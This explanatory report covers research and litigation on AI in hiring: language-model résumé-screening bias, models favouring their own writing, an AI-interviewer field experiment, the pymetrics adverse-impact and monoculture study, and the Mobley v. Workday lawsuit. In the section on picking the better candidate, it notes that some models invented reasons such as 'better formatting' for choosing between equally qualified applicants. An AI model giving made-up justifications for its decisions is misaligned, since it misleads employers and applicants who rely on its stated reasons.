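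### Why the direction changed

Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training explains the reversal. They think GPT-3.5-turbo reproduced prejudices in its training text, later post-training overcorrected, and developers have since started to reduce the overcorrection. OpenAI's models are consistent with this explanation, with racial gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 points in models from 2023, 2024 and 2026. But it remains a hypothesis because the study did not compare any model before and after post-training, and the study also included only one model from 2023.

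The paper also reports a correlation between the racial and sex gaps, which could mean that one mechanism favours both Black and female candidates, but the correlation depends on GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the other twelve models with both results, it is about zero (−0.07). Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gap in favour of women but no significant racial gap, and Llama-3.1-8B has the largest racial gap but a typical sex gap.

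*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, on 120 real résumés. Overall, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, so a preference for women did not begin in 2024. Yet most of the models suggested lower pay for women. Telling a model to be fair, or asking it to explain its answer, did not reliably reduce the bias. Asking for an explanation also made the models less likely to hire anyone, by up to 40%.

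The bias therefore seems to depend on the model, the prompt and the question. Gao and colleagues used one prompt and short, artificial candidate profiles. The job postings listed only the company, title, location and date, so the models had little basis for deciding who was suitable. The researchers also switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some newer models can use before answering. An employer who supplies full résumés and a detailed job description might see larger or smaller gaps.

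Gao and colleagues consider a preference for either group unacceptable because it violates equal treatment. Someone who cares more about equal outcomes might welcome a small advantage for candidates whom human employers disadvantage. But nobody openly chose that advantage, and its size varies from model to model, so it is a poor remedy for discrimination elsewhere.

### Models that prefer their own writing

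Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether a model that screens résumés favours text it wrote. They started with 2,245 résumés that people in 24 occupational categories had written before language models were widespread. They removed the opening summary from each and had a model write a new one based on the rest of the résumé. They then showed the same model only the two summaries and asked which was stronger. They limited the length of the new summaries and randomised the order of each pair, because models can favour longer text or a particular position.

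*Self-preference* here is the share of comparisons in which the model chose its own text minus the share in which it chose the alternative. A model with a self-preference of 82% chose its own summary about 91 times out of 100 and the human-written one about 9 times.

Eight of the nine models preferred their own summaries, by between 26% and 98%. A model might prefer its own summaries because they are better, so Xu and colleagues adjusted statistically for features such as word length, tone, sentence structure and similarity to the rest of the résumé. The five larger models still preferred their own summaries by 67% to 82%. These features measure quality imperfectly, so the researchers also asked 18 people to judge some of the summaries. The three models in this check tended to choose their own text even when the human judges preferred the original. This is better evidence that the preference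 isn't only about quality, but each comparison had only three judges, who each judged 30 pairs.

"Self-preference" may also be a slightly misleading name. GPT-4o usually chose its own summaries over human ones, but it chose those of another model, DeepSeek-V3, over its own. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over that of both rivals by 12% to 15.5% after adjustment, much less than it favoured its own text over human writing. Much of the effect is therefore probably a preference for the polished style that many language models share. When Xu and colleagues had the models revise the human summaries instead of replacing them, most models still favoured the revised versions, though generally by less.

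The researchers then simulated a shortlist. They gave a model ten résumés, one human-written and one model-written for each of five candidates, and asked it to choose four finalists. Depending on the occupation, the model-written résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list, with the largest advantage in business jobs such as sales and accounting. These figures probably overstate the effect in practice, because the two versions described the same person. Real applicants also differ in experience, which should reduce the influence of the summary's wording.

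This kind of bias is unfair even though it need not involve race, sex, age or disability. Suppose two applicants have identical careers, but one wrote her own résumé summary and the other used the same model as the employer. The second gets the interview because of a difference unrelated to the job. Neither applicant could have known which model would read the résumés. An audit of selection rates by race and sex may find nothing wrong, since people who write for themselves are not a protected group. If access to the right tool depends on income or language, as Xu and colleagues warn, the bias may also widen existing inequalities.

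Anyone can use a chatbot, and if everyone did, the unfairness to people who write for themselves might disappear. But the summary would then tell the employer less about the applicant, and a model such as DeepSeek-V3 would still favor applicants who guessed which tool to use.

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first instructed the model not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. The second took a majority vote among the original model and two much smaller ones that showed little self-preference.

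| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference, adjusted for quality | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| With the instruction | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| With the majority vote | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The vote looks like the better remedy, but it would have much of the same effect if the two small models voted at random. The original model would then decide the result only when they disagreed, which is half the time, so its self-preference would fall by half. GPT-4o's would drop from 82% to 41% without any improvement in judgement. The actual vote reduced self-preference somewhat more than that, but Xu and colleagues did not report whether it also made the panel worse at recognising strong candidates.

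### Whether the models pick the better candidate

A model could treat every group alike and still be useless at choosing employees. Since employers seldom learn how rejected applicants would have done, Castleman and colleagues created résumés with a known order of merit. Using 186 real job descriptions, they had language models write résumés that met every requirement, then removed one to three required qualifications or added one to three preferred ones. A candidate with all of another's relevant qualifications and at least one more should be chosen. The screening models could choose a candidate or abstain.

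The table gives results for five of the nine models. The ranges reflect whether Claude or Gemini had written the résumés.

| Model | Correct, one qualification apart | Correct, three apart | Share of all errors in which it chose the weaker candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 6% |
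| Llama-3.1-8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 65% |

When candidates differed by one qualification, Llama-3.3-70B chose the more qualified one less than half the time, but nearly all its errors were abstentions, which a human could review. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B was right more often but is arguably worse, because most of its errors ranked the weaker candidate higher. An employer who forces a model to rank everyone loses the benefit of abstention.

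Larger and newer models generally did better, so models released since then may have improved further. But the artificial résumés made the task easier. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit, the share of correct choices fell by an average of nine percentage points. They also point out that passing this test is a minimum requirement. Real applicants usually have different strengths, and a model that detects a missing qualification may still be poor at weighing experience against education.

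The researchers also gave the models pairs of equally qualified candidates, with names or awards that indicated race and sex. The right answer was to abstain. Most models chose a candidate in more than 10% of these pairs, and some invented reasons such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. When awards or memberships made race and sex explicit, the models wrongly chose white men 14% of the time and candidates from the other groups 24% of the time on average. Gao and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in newer models. When the researchers required a choice, GPT-5 showed almost no difference between the groups.

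Roy and colleagues found that results also depend on the form of the question. They made 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and tested four models. Scores from 0 to 100 reflected changes in qualifications that yes-or-no answers often did not. For a software job, MiniMax-M3 gave the basic résumé an average score of 72. The score fell to 59.5 when Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones. The model accepted all three versions every time when asked for a yes or no. The yes-or-no answers in Gao and colleagues' audit may therefore have hidden some effects of names.

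Scores mean different things in different models. The cut-off that best matched a model's yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73 across models, so an employer who changes models but keeps the cut-off may reject a different set of people.

When comparing two résumés directly, all four models chose the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. The models could also declare a tie, so this does not prove that they usually chose the weaker résumé. But an applicant's chances still depend on the order in which the software presents the résumés. An employer can detect the problem by running each comparison in both orders.

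Roy and colleagues compared surnames from India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with other surnames and found no significant effect on average, but individual scores could differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened software résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, though both names had scored 85 with the full résumé. Other examples went in the opposite direction. The researchers picked out these cases afterwards, so they are weak evidence of caste bias, but they show how unstable a single score can be.

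Adding more AI to the process does not necessarily help. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) replaced a single judgement with an exchange between two AI agents, one acting for the applicant and the other for the employer. Different applications could get through even when the overall pass rate stayed similar, and some that were selected once were not selected when the researchers ran the process again. The résumés were artificial, so the study could not show which method chose better employees.

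### Interviews led by AI

The strongest evidence that AI can help applicants comes from job interviews. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for real jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. According to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025), these were entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines, and the recruitment firm PSG Global Solutions provided the AI interviewer. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made the hiring decisions.

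In a 2025 abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), Jabarian and Henkel report that applicants interviewed by an AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer, 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to be in it after 30 days. Professional recruiters had predicted worse results from the AI. The 17% figure counts all applicants, including those who never got a job, and is close to the 18% increase in starts. So the AI group's new employees were probably no more likely to stay than the others, but there were more of them. Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in these employees' productivity.

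They explain this by the variation among human interviewers. The AI interviewed more consistently while still responding to what each applicant said, and it drew out more information relevant to the decision. This may help a capable applicant who would otherwise have had a careless interviewer. The defence differs from the usual one for résumé screening because the AI gave applicants a chance to show what they could do and left the decision to a person. It also fits the surveys in which most people objected to AI making the final decision.

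The applicants seem to have been fairly comfortable with the AI interviewer. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that nearly four in five of those who had a choice picked the AI, though the earlier appointments it offered may explain some of this. But applicants rated the AI as less natural than a human, technical faults disrupted about 7% of its interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review its notes.

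Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence about real hiring than the tests on artificial résumés. But the experiment covers only one provider and one type of job, as *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, points out. It also compares applicants with each other, so it does not show that offers would rise by 12% if the AI interviewed everyone. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies would still hire the same number of people.

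## One vendor's tests across 156 employers

Most of the experiments on language models used invented applicants and examined only the model's answers. Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of what happened to real people screened by an older kind of software. The records came from pymetrics, the company that screens applicants with short online games. They cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

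In the pymetrics records, each applicant keeps one identification number across all employers, so researchers can see whether someone rejected by one employer was also rejected by others, which a single employer's files don't show. Researchers can therefore use the records to test what happens under *algorithmic monoculture*, where many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Critics fear that the same groups and individuals will then lose out again and again.

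### One set of games, many decisions

Each pymetrics model scores how closely an applicant's game play resembles that of current staff, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined the company's code in the summer of 2020 and reported their findings in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*. That version of the code turned each person's play into 64 features, then looked for the boundary that best separated a client's strong employees from a sample of other players.

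Pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any application within the next 330 days. Twelve of the games are the same for every position. Employers usually have different models, but these rely largely on the same record of an applicant's play.

On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues count each of these as a rejection, which is an assumption because the employer made the final decision and the researchers could not see it. The assumption is reasonable at this volume, since a recruiter with some 1,400 recommended applications for a typical position has little reason to read the rest. It would be less safe in smaller searches. The paper cites research in which applicants from the bottom half of a ranking still made the shortlist 18% to 31% of the time.

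### How pooling hides a disparity

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold. Pymetrics' researchers had earlier reported pooled results and found nothing that would prompt an investigation.

But US guidelines test for adverse impact job by job, and an invented example shows why that matters.

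| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 150 of 500 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 0.60 |
| Job B | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 450 of 1,000 (45%) | 550 of 1,000 (55%) | 0.82 |

The pooled ratio passes the four-fifths rule although job A fails it badly. Pooling can hide even more when the groups apply for different jobs. If 800 of the 1,000 Black applicants had applied for job B, and neither filter had changed, the pooled rates would be 54% and 55%, a ratio of 0.98. Pooling can also produce a low ratio when both filters treat everyone alike, if one group mostly applies for the job with the stricter filter.

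Bommasani and colleagues therefore separately tested each position with at least 30 applicants of known race. They looked for a ratio below 0.8 that was also statistically significant. Hundreds of tests will yield some significant results by chance, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence than a single test would and aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the positive results.

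| | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | Recommendations lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 647 |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1,519 |

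The last column shows how many more recommendations each group would have received if its members had been recommended for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group. For Black applicants, the shortfall equals 29% of their applications to those positions.

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data, not of all 1,746. Without the correction, the count would be 136 positions, or 17.6%. The 82 positions were large, with about 490 applications each from Black applicants, compared with no more than about 200 for the average position tested, so a tenth of the positions could receive a quarter of the applications. Large positions are overrepresented partly because a gap of a given size is easier to detect in a large group, and smaller positions with the same gap may have been missed. Even among the 82, roughly 19 positions accounted for 80% of the affected applications,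 so a vendor that checked its results by position could have found most of the problem in a few positions.

Results also varied by occupation. After correction, the researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions, but only 2 of 64 in sales. Sex made much less difference, with adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

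About 60% of applicants did not state their race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the affected people and positions. They are probably right about the counts, but the gap could be larger or smaller among people who did not answer. The study also applies an American standard to a worldwide pool of applicants. Only 16% were known to live in the United States, and more than half gave no country.

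Adverse impact also does not prove that anyone broke the law, since an employer can still defend a practice as job related. The researchers could not assess that defence because they had no measure of how well people would have done the work.

### Why the vendor's checks did not prevent it

The games do not ask about race, and Wilson and colleagues confirmed that the models received no demographic data. But other features can still act as proxies, as they did in Amazon's résumés. If groups differ on average in how they play, perhaps because of schooling, a model that gives higher scores to applicants who resemble current staff can favour the group most of those staff belong to. This probably explains the disparities, though Bommasani and colleagues did not trace them to particular games.

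In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) says that it removes bias from each of its algorithms, and argues that a company can at least correct a biased algorithm, unlike a biased recruiter. Wilson and colleagues describe how a data scientist searches for a combination of features that predicts well with little bias, then tests the model on a sample of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal shares from each protected group. If no version reaches an impact ratio of 0.8, pymetrics does not release the model. The auditors tried to get a biased model past this check by using skewed training data, but failed.

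Pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there, although the university team controlled the tests and kept the right to publish unfavourable results. The audit's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. It established that models passed the company's test before release but did not cover results among real applicants.

A model that passes in the laboratory can fail in use because the applicants for a particular job may differ from the test sample in ways that affect their scores. The sample comes from the company's whole database, whereas applicants select themselves. The cut-off also affects the result. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. A cut-off that passes 50% of the higher-scoring group passes 42% of the other, a ratio of 0.84. If a stricter cut-off passes 20% of the higher-scoring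 group, it passes 15% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.74, although no one's score has changed. Pymetrics tested its models at two cut-offs, but an employer's applicants may produce pass rates outside the range it tested.

The search may also leave little margin. When accuracy and equal pass rates conflict, the most accurate model that still reaches 0.8 will tend to sit just above that threshold, and a small change in who applies can push it below. The fairness test is then another proxy objective, and optimising for it can produce a model that passes without achieving the fairness the test is meant to measure.

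According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics also tested its models on real applicants after release. The audit did not cover these later checks, which should have caught the disparities.

### Rejection from every position

A single employer's figures can show a disparity between groups, but they can't show *systemic rejection*, in which an applicant is rejected from every position they applied for. Among people who applied for four positions through pymetrics, 10% received no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied for ten.

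Some people will fail everywhere through bad luck, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated how often this would happen if the decisions had nothing to do with each other. For an applicant to k positions with selection rates s₁ to s_k,

P(no recommendation) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − s_k).

If three positions recommend 60%, 50% and 40% of applicants and their rejections are independent, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 12% of people who apply to all three would be rejected by all three. The researchers calculated this rate for the positions each person had chosen and averaged the results. The observed rate of rejection from every position was higher than this average at every number of applications. As a rough guide, if every application had the average 41.8% chance of rejection, independent of the others, 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected by all of them, and about 0.02% of people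 who applied to ten.

Only 522 people applied for exactly ten positions, so the 4% figure for that group represents about 21 people. The general finding is much firmer, because more than 500,000 people applied more than once and the difference from the baseline is far too large to be chance.

The excess is harder to interpret because independence is an odd standard for hiring. Competent employers ought to agree to some extent about who is suitable. Suppose half the applicants are strong and face a 20% chance of rejection at each employer, and half are weak and face 60%. The average is 40%, so the baseline for ten rejections is 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.01%. But if ten employers judge these applicants separately, with no shared algorithm, the rate is ½(0.2¹⁰ + 0.6¹⁰), or about 0.3%, which is nearly 30 times the baseline.

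Bommasani and colleagues address this worry with data from Kline, Rose and Walters' audit of 108 large companies. They treated applications with the same name and personal traits as coming from one applicant, and found that applicants were rejected from every job about as often as the baseline predicts. They suggest that the excess may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally attractive to employers. That removes the differences in quality that would lead separate employers to agree, so real applicants to the same 108 companies might well have shown an excess too. The companies in the audit also contacted only about a quarter of applicants, which made the baseline for ten applications 6.4%, higher than the 4%. Ten employers who decide independently can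 therefore reject more people across the board than ten who share a vendor, if the independent employers are more selective.

Pymetrics reuses old results, which is a clear source of shared error. Someone who plays badly because of a headache carries that performance into every application for up to 330 days. Random error normally evens out over many openings, but it cannot if every employer works from the same measurement. Some employers even shared the whole model. The researchers found 42 models that served more than one company, so someone applying to a second company could get the identical score again. Very few applicants were in that position.

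### What applying more widely would achieve

The people who failed everywhere may have applied for the wrong jobs. This is easy to check with software because a model can score someone who never applied. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and obtained usable results for 939 of them from 495 models. Each of the 939 would have received recommendations from at least 52 models, about 11% of the total.

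Nobody applies for 495 jobs across several industries and countries, so the researchers also ran a more realistic test. They linked two models whenever at least one real person had applied through both. For each sampled applicant, they collected all the models linked to the ones that person had faced. This raised the average from 1.23 models per applicant to 145, representing jobs that people with similar interests had sought. From each applicant's set, they drew a given number of models at random and counted how many applicants failed all of the models drawn for them.

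In the simulation, systemic rejection fell below 0.1% at 25 applications, whereas 10 would be enough if outcomes were independent. This is as if each application cut the risk by about a quarter in the simulation and by half under independence, since 0.76²⁵ and 0.5¹⁰ are both about 0.001. The figure of 25 is somewhat uncertain, because 0.1% of 939 people is less than one person. Getting an interview would take more applications still, because a recommendation only puts an applicant in the pool that a recruiter may read.

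The simulation shows that the models are far from unanimous, but it cannot show whether the people who needed many attempts were poor candidates or good ones whom the games assessed wrongly. The findings may not apply to other software, because the data end in 2022, the company changed hands that year, and game scores may behave quite differently from a language model's assessments of résumés.

### The moral case against monoculture

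If the people who fail everywhere really are unsuitable, it is not obvious that anyone has wronged them. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) describes monoculture as a severe bottleneck that people must pass through to reach many opportunities. It says that such bottlenecks are becoming common because few organisations can afford to build their own systems, and that over 60% of the hundred largest US companies use the same résumé-screening service. It also cites the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, who argue that excluding people on this scale is unfair to them even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

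When employers share a test, its errors fall on fewer people, even if it is as accurate as separate tests would be. Suppose ten employers each test the same 100 equally good applicants and wrongly fail 20% of them. That makes 200 wrongful rejections among 1,000 decisions, whether the employers share a test or use different ones. If the tests' errors are independent, about three-quarters of the applicants are wrongly rejected one, two or three times, and the chance that a given person fails all ten tests is about one in ten million. If the employers share a test, 20 people are rejected by all ten employers and the other 80 by none.

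Creel, who also co-wrote the pymetrics study, supports the argument with contractualism, a theory that condemns arrangements which someone affected by them could reasonably reject. As Hedden and Raghavan (2026) summarise her reasoning in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, the excluded can reasonably reject monoculture if some cheap and workable alternative would reduce systemic exclusion instead of moving it to other people. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening. In the example, if all ten employers let through a random 10% of the 20 people who failed the shared test, each of them would have a 65% chance of getting past at least one employer (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

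### Hedden and Raghavan's reply

Hedden and Raghavan think the exclusion argument fails, mainly because the number of jobs is roughly fixed. If there are 80 jobs for the 100 applicants, 20 people end up without one whether or not the employers share a test. They imagine firms that all use the same ranking and hire in turn. The first firm takes the top candidate, the second takes the runner-up, and so on, so rejection by one firm does not mean rejection by all. They argue that getting past more screens does little for someone who still does not get a job.

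This is a strong argument against the claim that monoculture increases unemployment. It also shows that the pymetrics figures for systemic rejection do not, on their own, measure how many people stayed out of work. But the argument assumes that firms move down a shared list, which does not quite fit pymetrics because it used a cut-off. An applicant who scores 0.45 remains "not recommended" however many higher scorers have found jobs elsewhere, and with some 1,400 recommended applications for a typical position, the employer never has to look that far down.

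They also deny that monoculture is especially likely to shut out a whole racial or other social group. Although one algorithm is more likely to rank a group last than 90 different algorithms are to all do so, people can miss out without being last on anyone's list. A candidate whom two firms both rank second gets nothing if the firms have different favourites. Whether a shared or a varied system is riskier for a group depends on how biased the available algorithms are. The pymetrics data cannot settle this because they don't show how the same employers would have treated the same applicants with separate vendors.

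The pymetrics study supports the defenders on one point. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues could examine 156 employers at once only because one company held all the records. But such access requires the company's consent, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing data.

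The sharpest disagreement is about effects over time. Even if the same number of people miss out each year, it matters whether they are the same people, because long unemployment uses up savings, damages health and makes the next interview harder to get. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm will respond to recent job performance and new credentials, so its ranking will change. They describe a monoculture that judges people only on fixed traits as a caricature. They also show that separate algorithms, too, can leave the same person jobless year after year.

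Pymetrics comes fairly close to locking rejected applicants out. Its games measure mental traits, so a new diploma or a good year at work does not enter the score, and applicants cannot play again for 330 days. The lockout was never complete, because the models differ between employers and the recommendation is only the first stage of hiring. Still, the argument that monoculture can be tolerable depends on scores that people can improve, and the one large system for which there are data largely lacked this feature.

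They also worry less than the critics about the need to apply widely. When employers judge independently, each extra application gives an applicant another chance, which favours people with the time and money to send many. A shared test reduces that advantage. This is a fair point, but it does little to help someone whom the shared test has misjudged.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously a different objection, that monoculture wastes information. In one of their simulations, firms hire from 1,000 candidates whose true worth has a variance of 1, using estimates with an error variance of 0.25. The opening section used r for the fraction of a candidate's apparent advantage that is real. With one shared estimate, r is 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. Averaging ten independent estimates cuts the error variance to 0.025 and raises r to 0.98. Firms with separate estimates hired better people than firms that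 shared a single one, and firms that pooled all their estimates into one average did best.

In another simulation, firms hired from 100 candidates over 200 rounds, always choosing whoever currently looked best. Firms again hired better when they started with separate opinions than with one shared opinion, because a candidate whom one firm underrated could still prove themselves at another. Pooling all the early information also led to better hiring than either.

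So the best system in their simulations is a monoculture that combines many independent assessments. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build it cheaply, since someone would first have to make all those assessments. They expect competition to help, because a firm that looks for new information can hire good people its rivals overlook. Pymetrics had many models but drew on one play-through of mostly the same games, so it lacked the independent information that makes pooling worthwhile.

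## The lawsuit against Workday and the laws on auditing hiring tools

Bommasani and colleagues could measure disparities at pymetrics because the company let them see its records. A rejected applicant who suspects a vendor's software usually has to sue to get that kind of evidence. The leading American case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Reuters describes it as the first proposed class action to broadly target the algorithms in AI screening software (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

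### Mobley's complaint

Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40, and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegations. He has a finance degree from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's platform, and all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard Enterprise that closely matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

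A hundred rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. If each application had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of being rejected every time would be about 0.6% (0.95¹⁰⁰). If each had a 1% chance, which is not unusual for a job that draws hundreds of applicants, it would be 37%. The email at 1:50 a.m. suggests that software sent the rejection, but the software could have been applying a simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence.

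### Whether a software vendor can be liable

The federal laws on race, sex, age and disability discrimination apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. On 12 July 2024, Judge Rita Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But the laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a task they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants, whether people or software carry out the task.

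Lin contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date and discards everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet is not the employer's agent, because its software has no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools allegedly help make that decision by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. It seemed to Lin that if the law did not cover vendors, nobody would be liable for that discrimination when the employer didn't know.

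Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination because knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim. The ruling therefore means Workday could be liable if Mobley proves his case. It does not bind other courts.

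### A collective of older applicants

In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval to a *collective action* on the age claim. A collective action includes only people who opt in, whereas a class action usually includes everyone eligible who doesn't opt out. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". The phrase means that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person, and that either the employer received the result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

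Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the test for preliminary approval a "low bar". Mobley only had to make substantial allegations that the members had faced a common policy. The immediate effect was to notify potential members of the case. Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software during the period, so the notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin answered that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

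Workday also argued that many applicants were not qualified for the jobs they sought. Lin reasoned that the alleged injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants can ask the court to stop the practice without showing that they would have been hired. Their qualifications could still matter if they seek damages.

### The rulings of 2026

The case grew to include three more named plaintiffs, claims of sex discrimination and claims under California law. In March 2026, according to HR Dive, Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law does not protect job applicants. She dismissed some of the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them. Bussing writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order changed little and the case carries on.

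Most of the amended claims survived. On 22 June, Lin ruled that California law could apply to applicants and jobs outside California, because Workday allegedly designed and ran its tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records that in July a judge refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims.

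Judge Lin refused to dismiss most of the challenged claims, and the plaintiffs did not ask her to certify a class until September. ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* wrongly reported that she had ruled a class action would go ahead.

### Gaps in employment as a sign of illness

Jill Hughes brought the revived disability claim, which HR Dive reports concerns asthma and cancer survivorship. According to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood), the complaint alleges that hiring algorithms can pick up "proxy indicators of illness", such as medical leave or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery. Reuters gives gaps in employment as an example.

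A gap in employment can be a proxy for serious illness even if most people with a gap were never seriously ill. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants have had a serious illness, and 60 of them have a gap. Of the other 900, 90 have a gap for some other reason, such as raising children.

| | Applicants | With a gap | Pass if the filter rejects every gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a serious illness | 100 | 60 | 40 (40%) |
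| Did not | 900 | 90 | 810 (90%) |

Only 60 of the 150 people with gaps have been ill, so a gap is a poor way to tell whether a particular person has been ill. But the filter passes people who have been ill at less than half the rate of everyone else, an impact ratio of 0.44. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the software using medical records.

Workday told Reuters that its software considers only whether applicants are qualified and ignores protected traits such as age and disability. This doesn't fully answer Hughes, because an employer or a model might treat continuous employment as a qualification. But the claim depends on whether Workday's tools respond to employment gaps, which the June ruling did not decide.

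### The proposed class and Workday's reply

In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class covering race, sex, age and disability. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that they argued individual lawsuits were unrealistic because of their cost and complexity. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains the plaintiffs' theory that Workday's tools rely on past hiring data and apply common screening logic across employers. If so, one trial could establish for the whole class whether the tools produce unequal results.

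The motion concerns three features.

| Feature | Developer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate Skills Match | Workday | Extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low" |
| Spotlight | HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024 | Measures how well an application fits the opening |
| Fetch | HiredScore | Suggests past applicants to recruiters who are filling a new job |

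Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes in detail. One opposes the class, and the other asks Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Workday argues that the workers cannot show that its tools affected them in the same way (Hoff, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, 2026). Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

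Workday says it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. More than 11,500 organisations use its software. Each one chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them, and recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. Whether Workday acted as an employer's agent would then depend on the job, so a single trial for everyone would be impractical.

The differences between the features help Workday's case. A low match label might get an applicant rejected, while Fetch can harm someone only by failing to suggest them for a job they may never hear about. Bias in one feature would therefore be little evidence of bias in the others. Employers also configure the features differently, and one that ignores the labels has not really handed over its decision. At pymetrics, the disparities were concentrated in a minority of positions, so an average across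 all of Workday's customers might be inaccurate for most of them.

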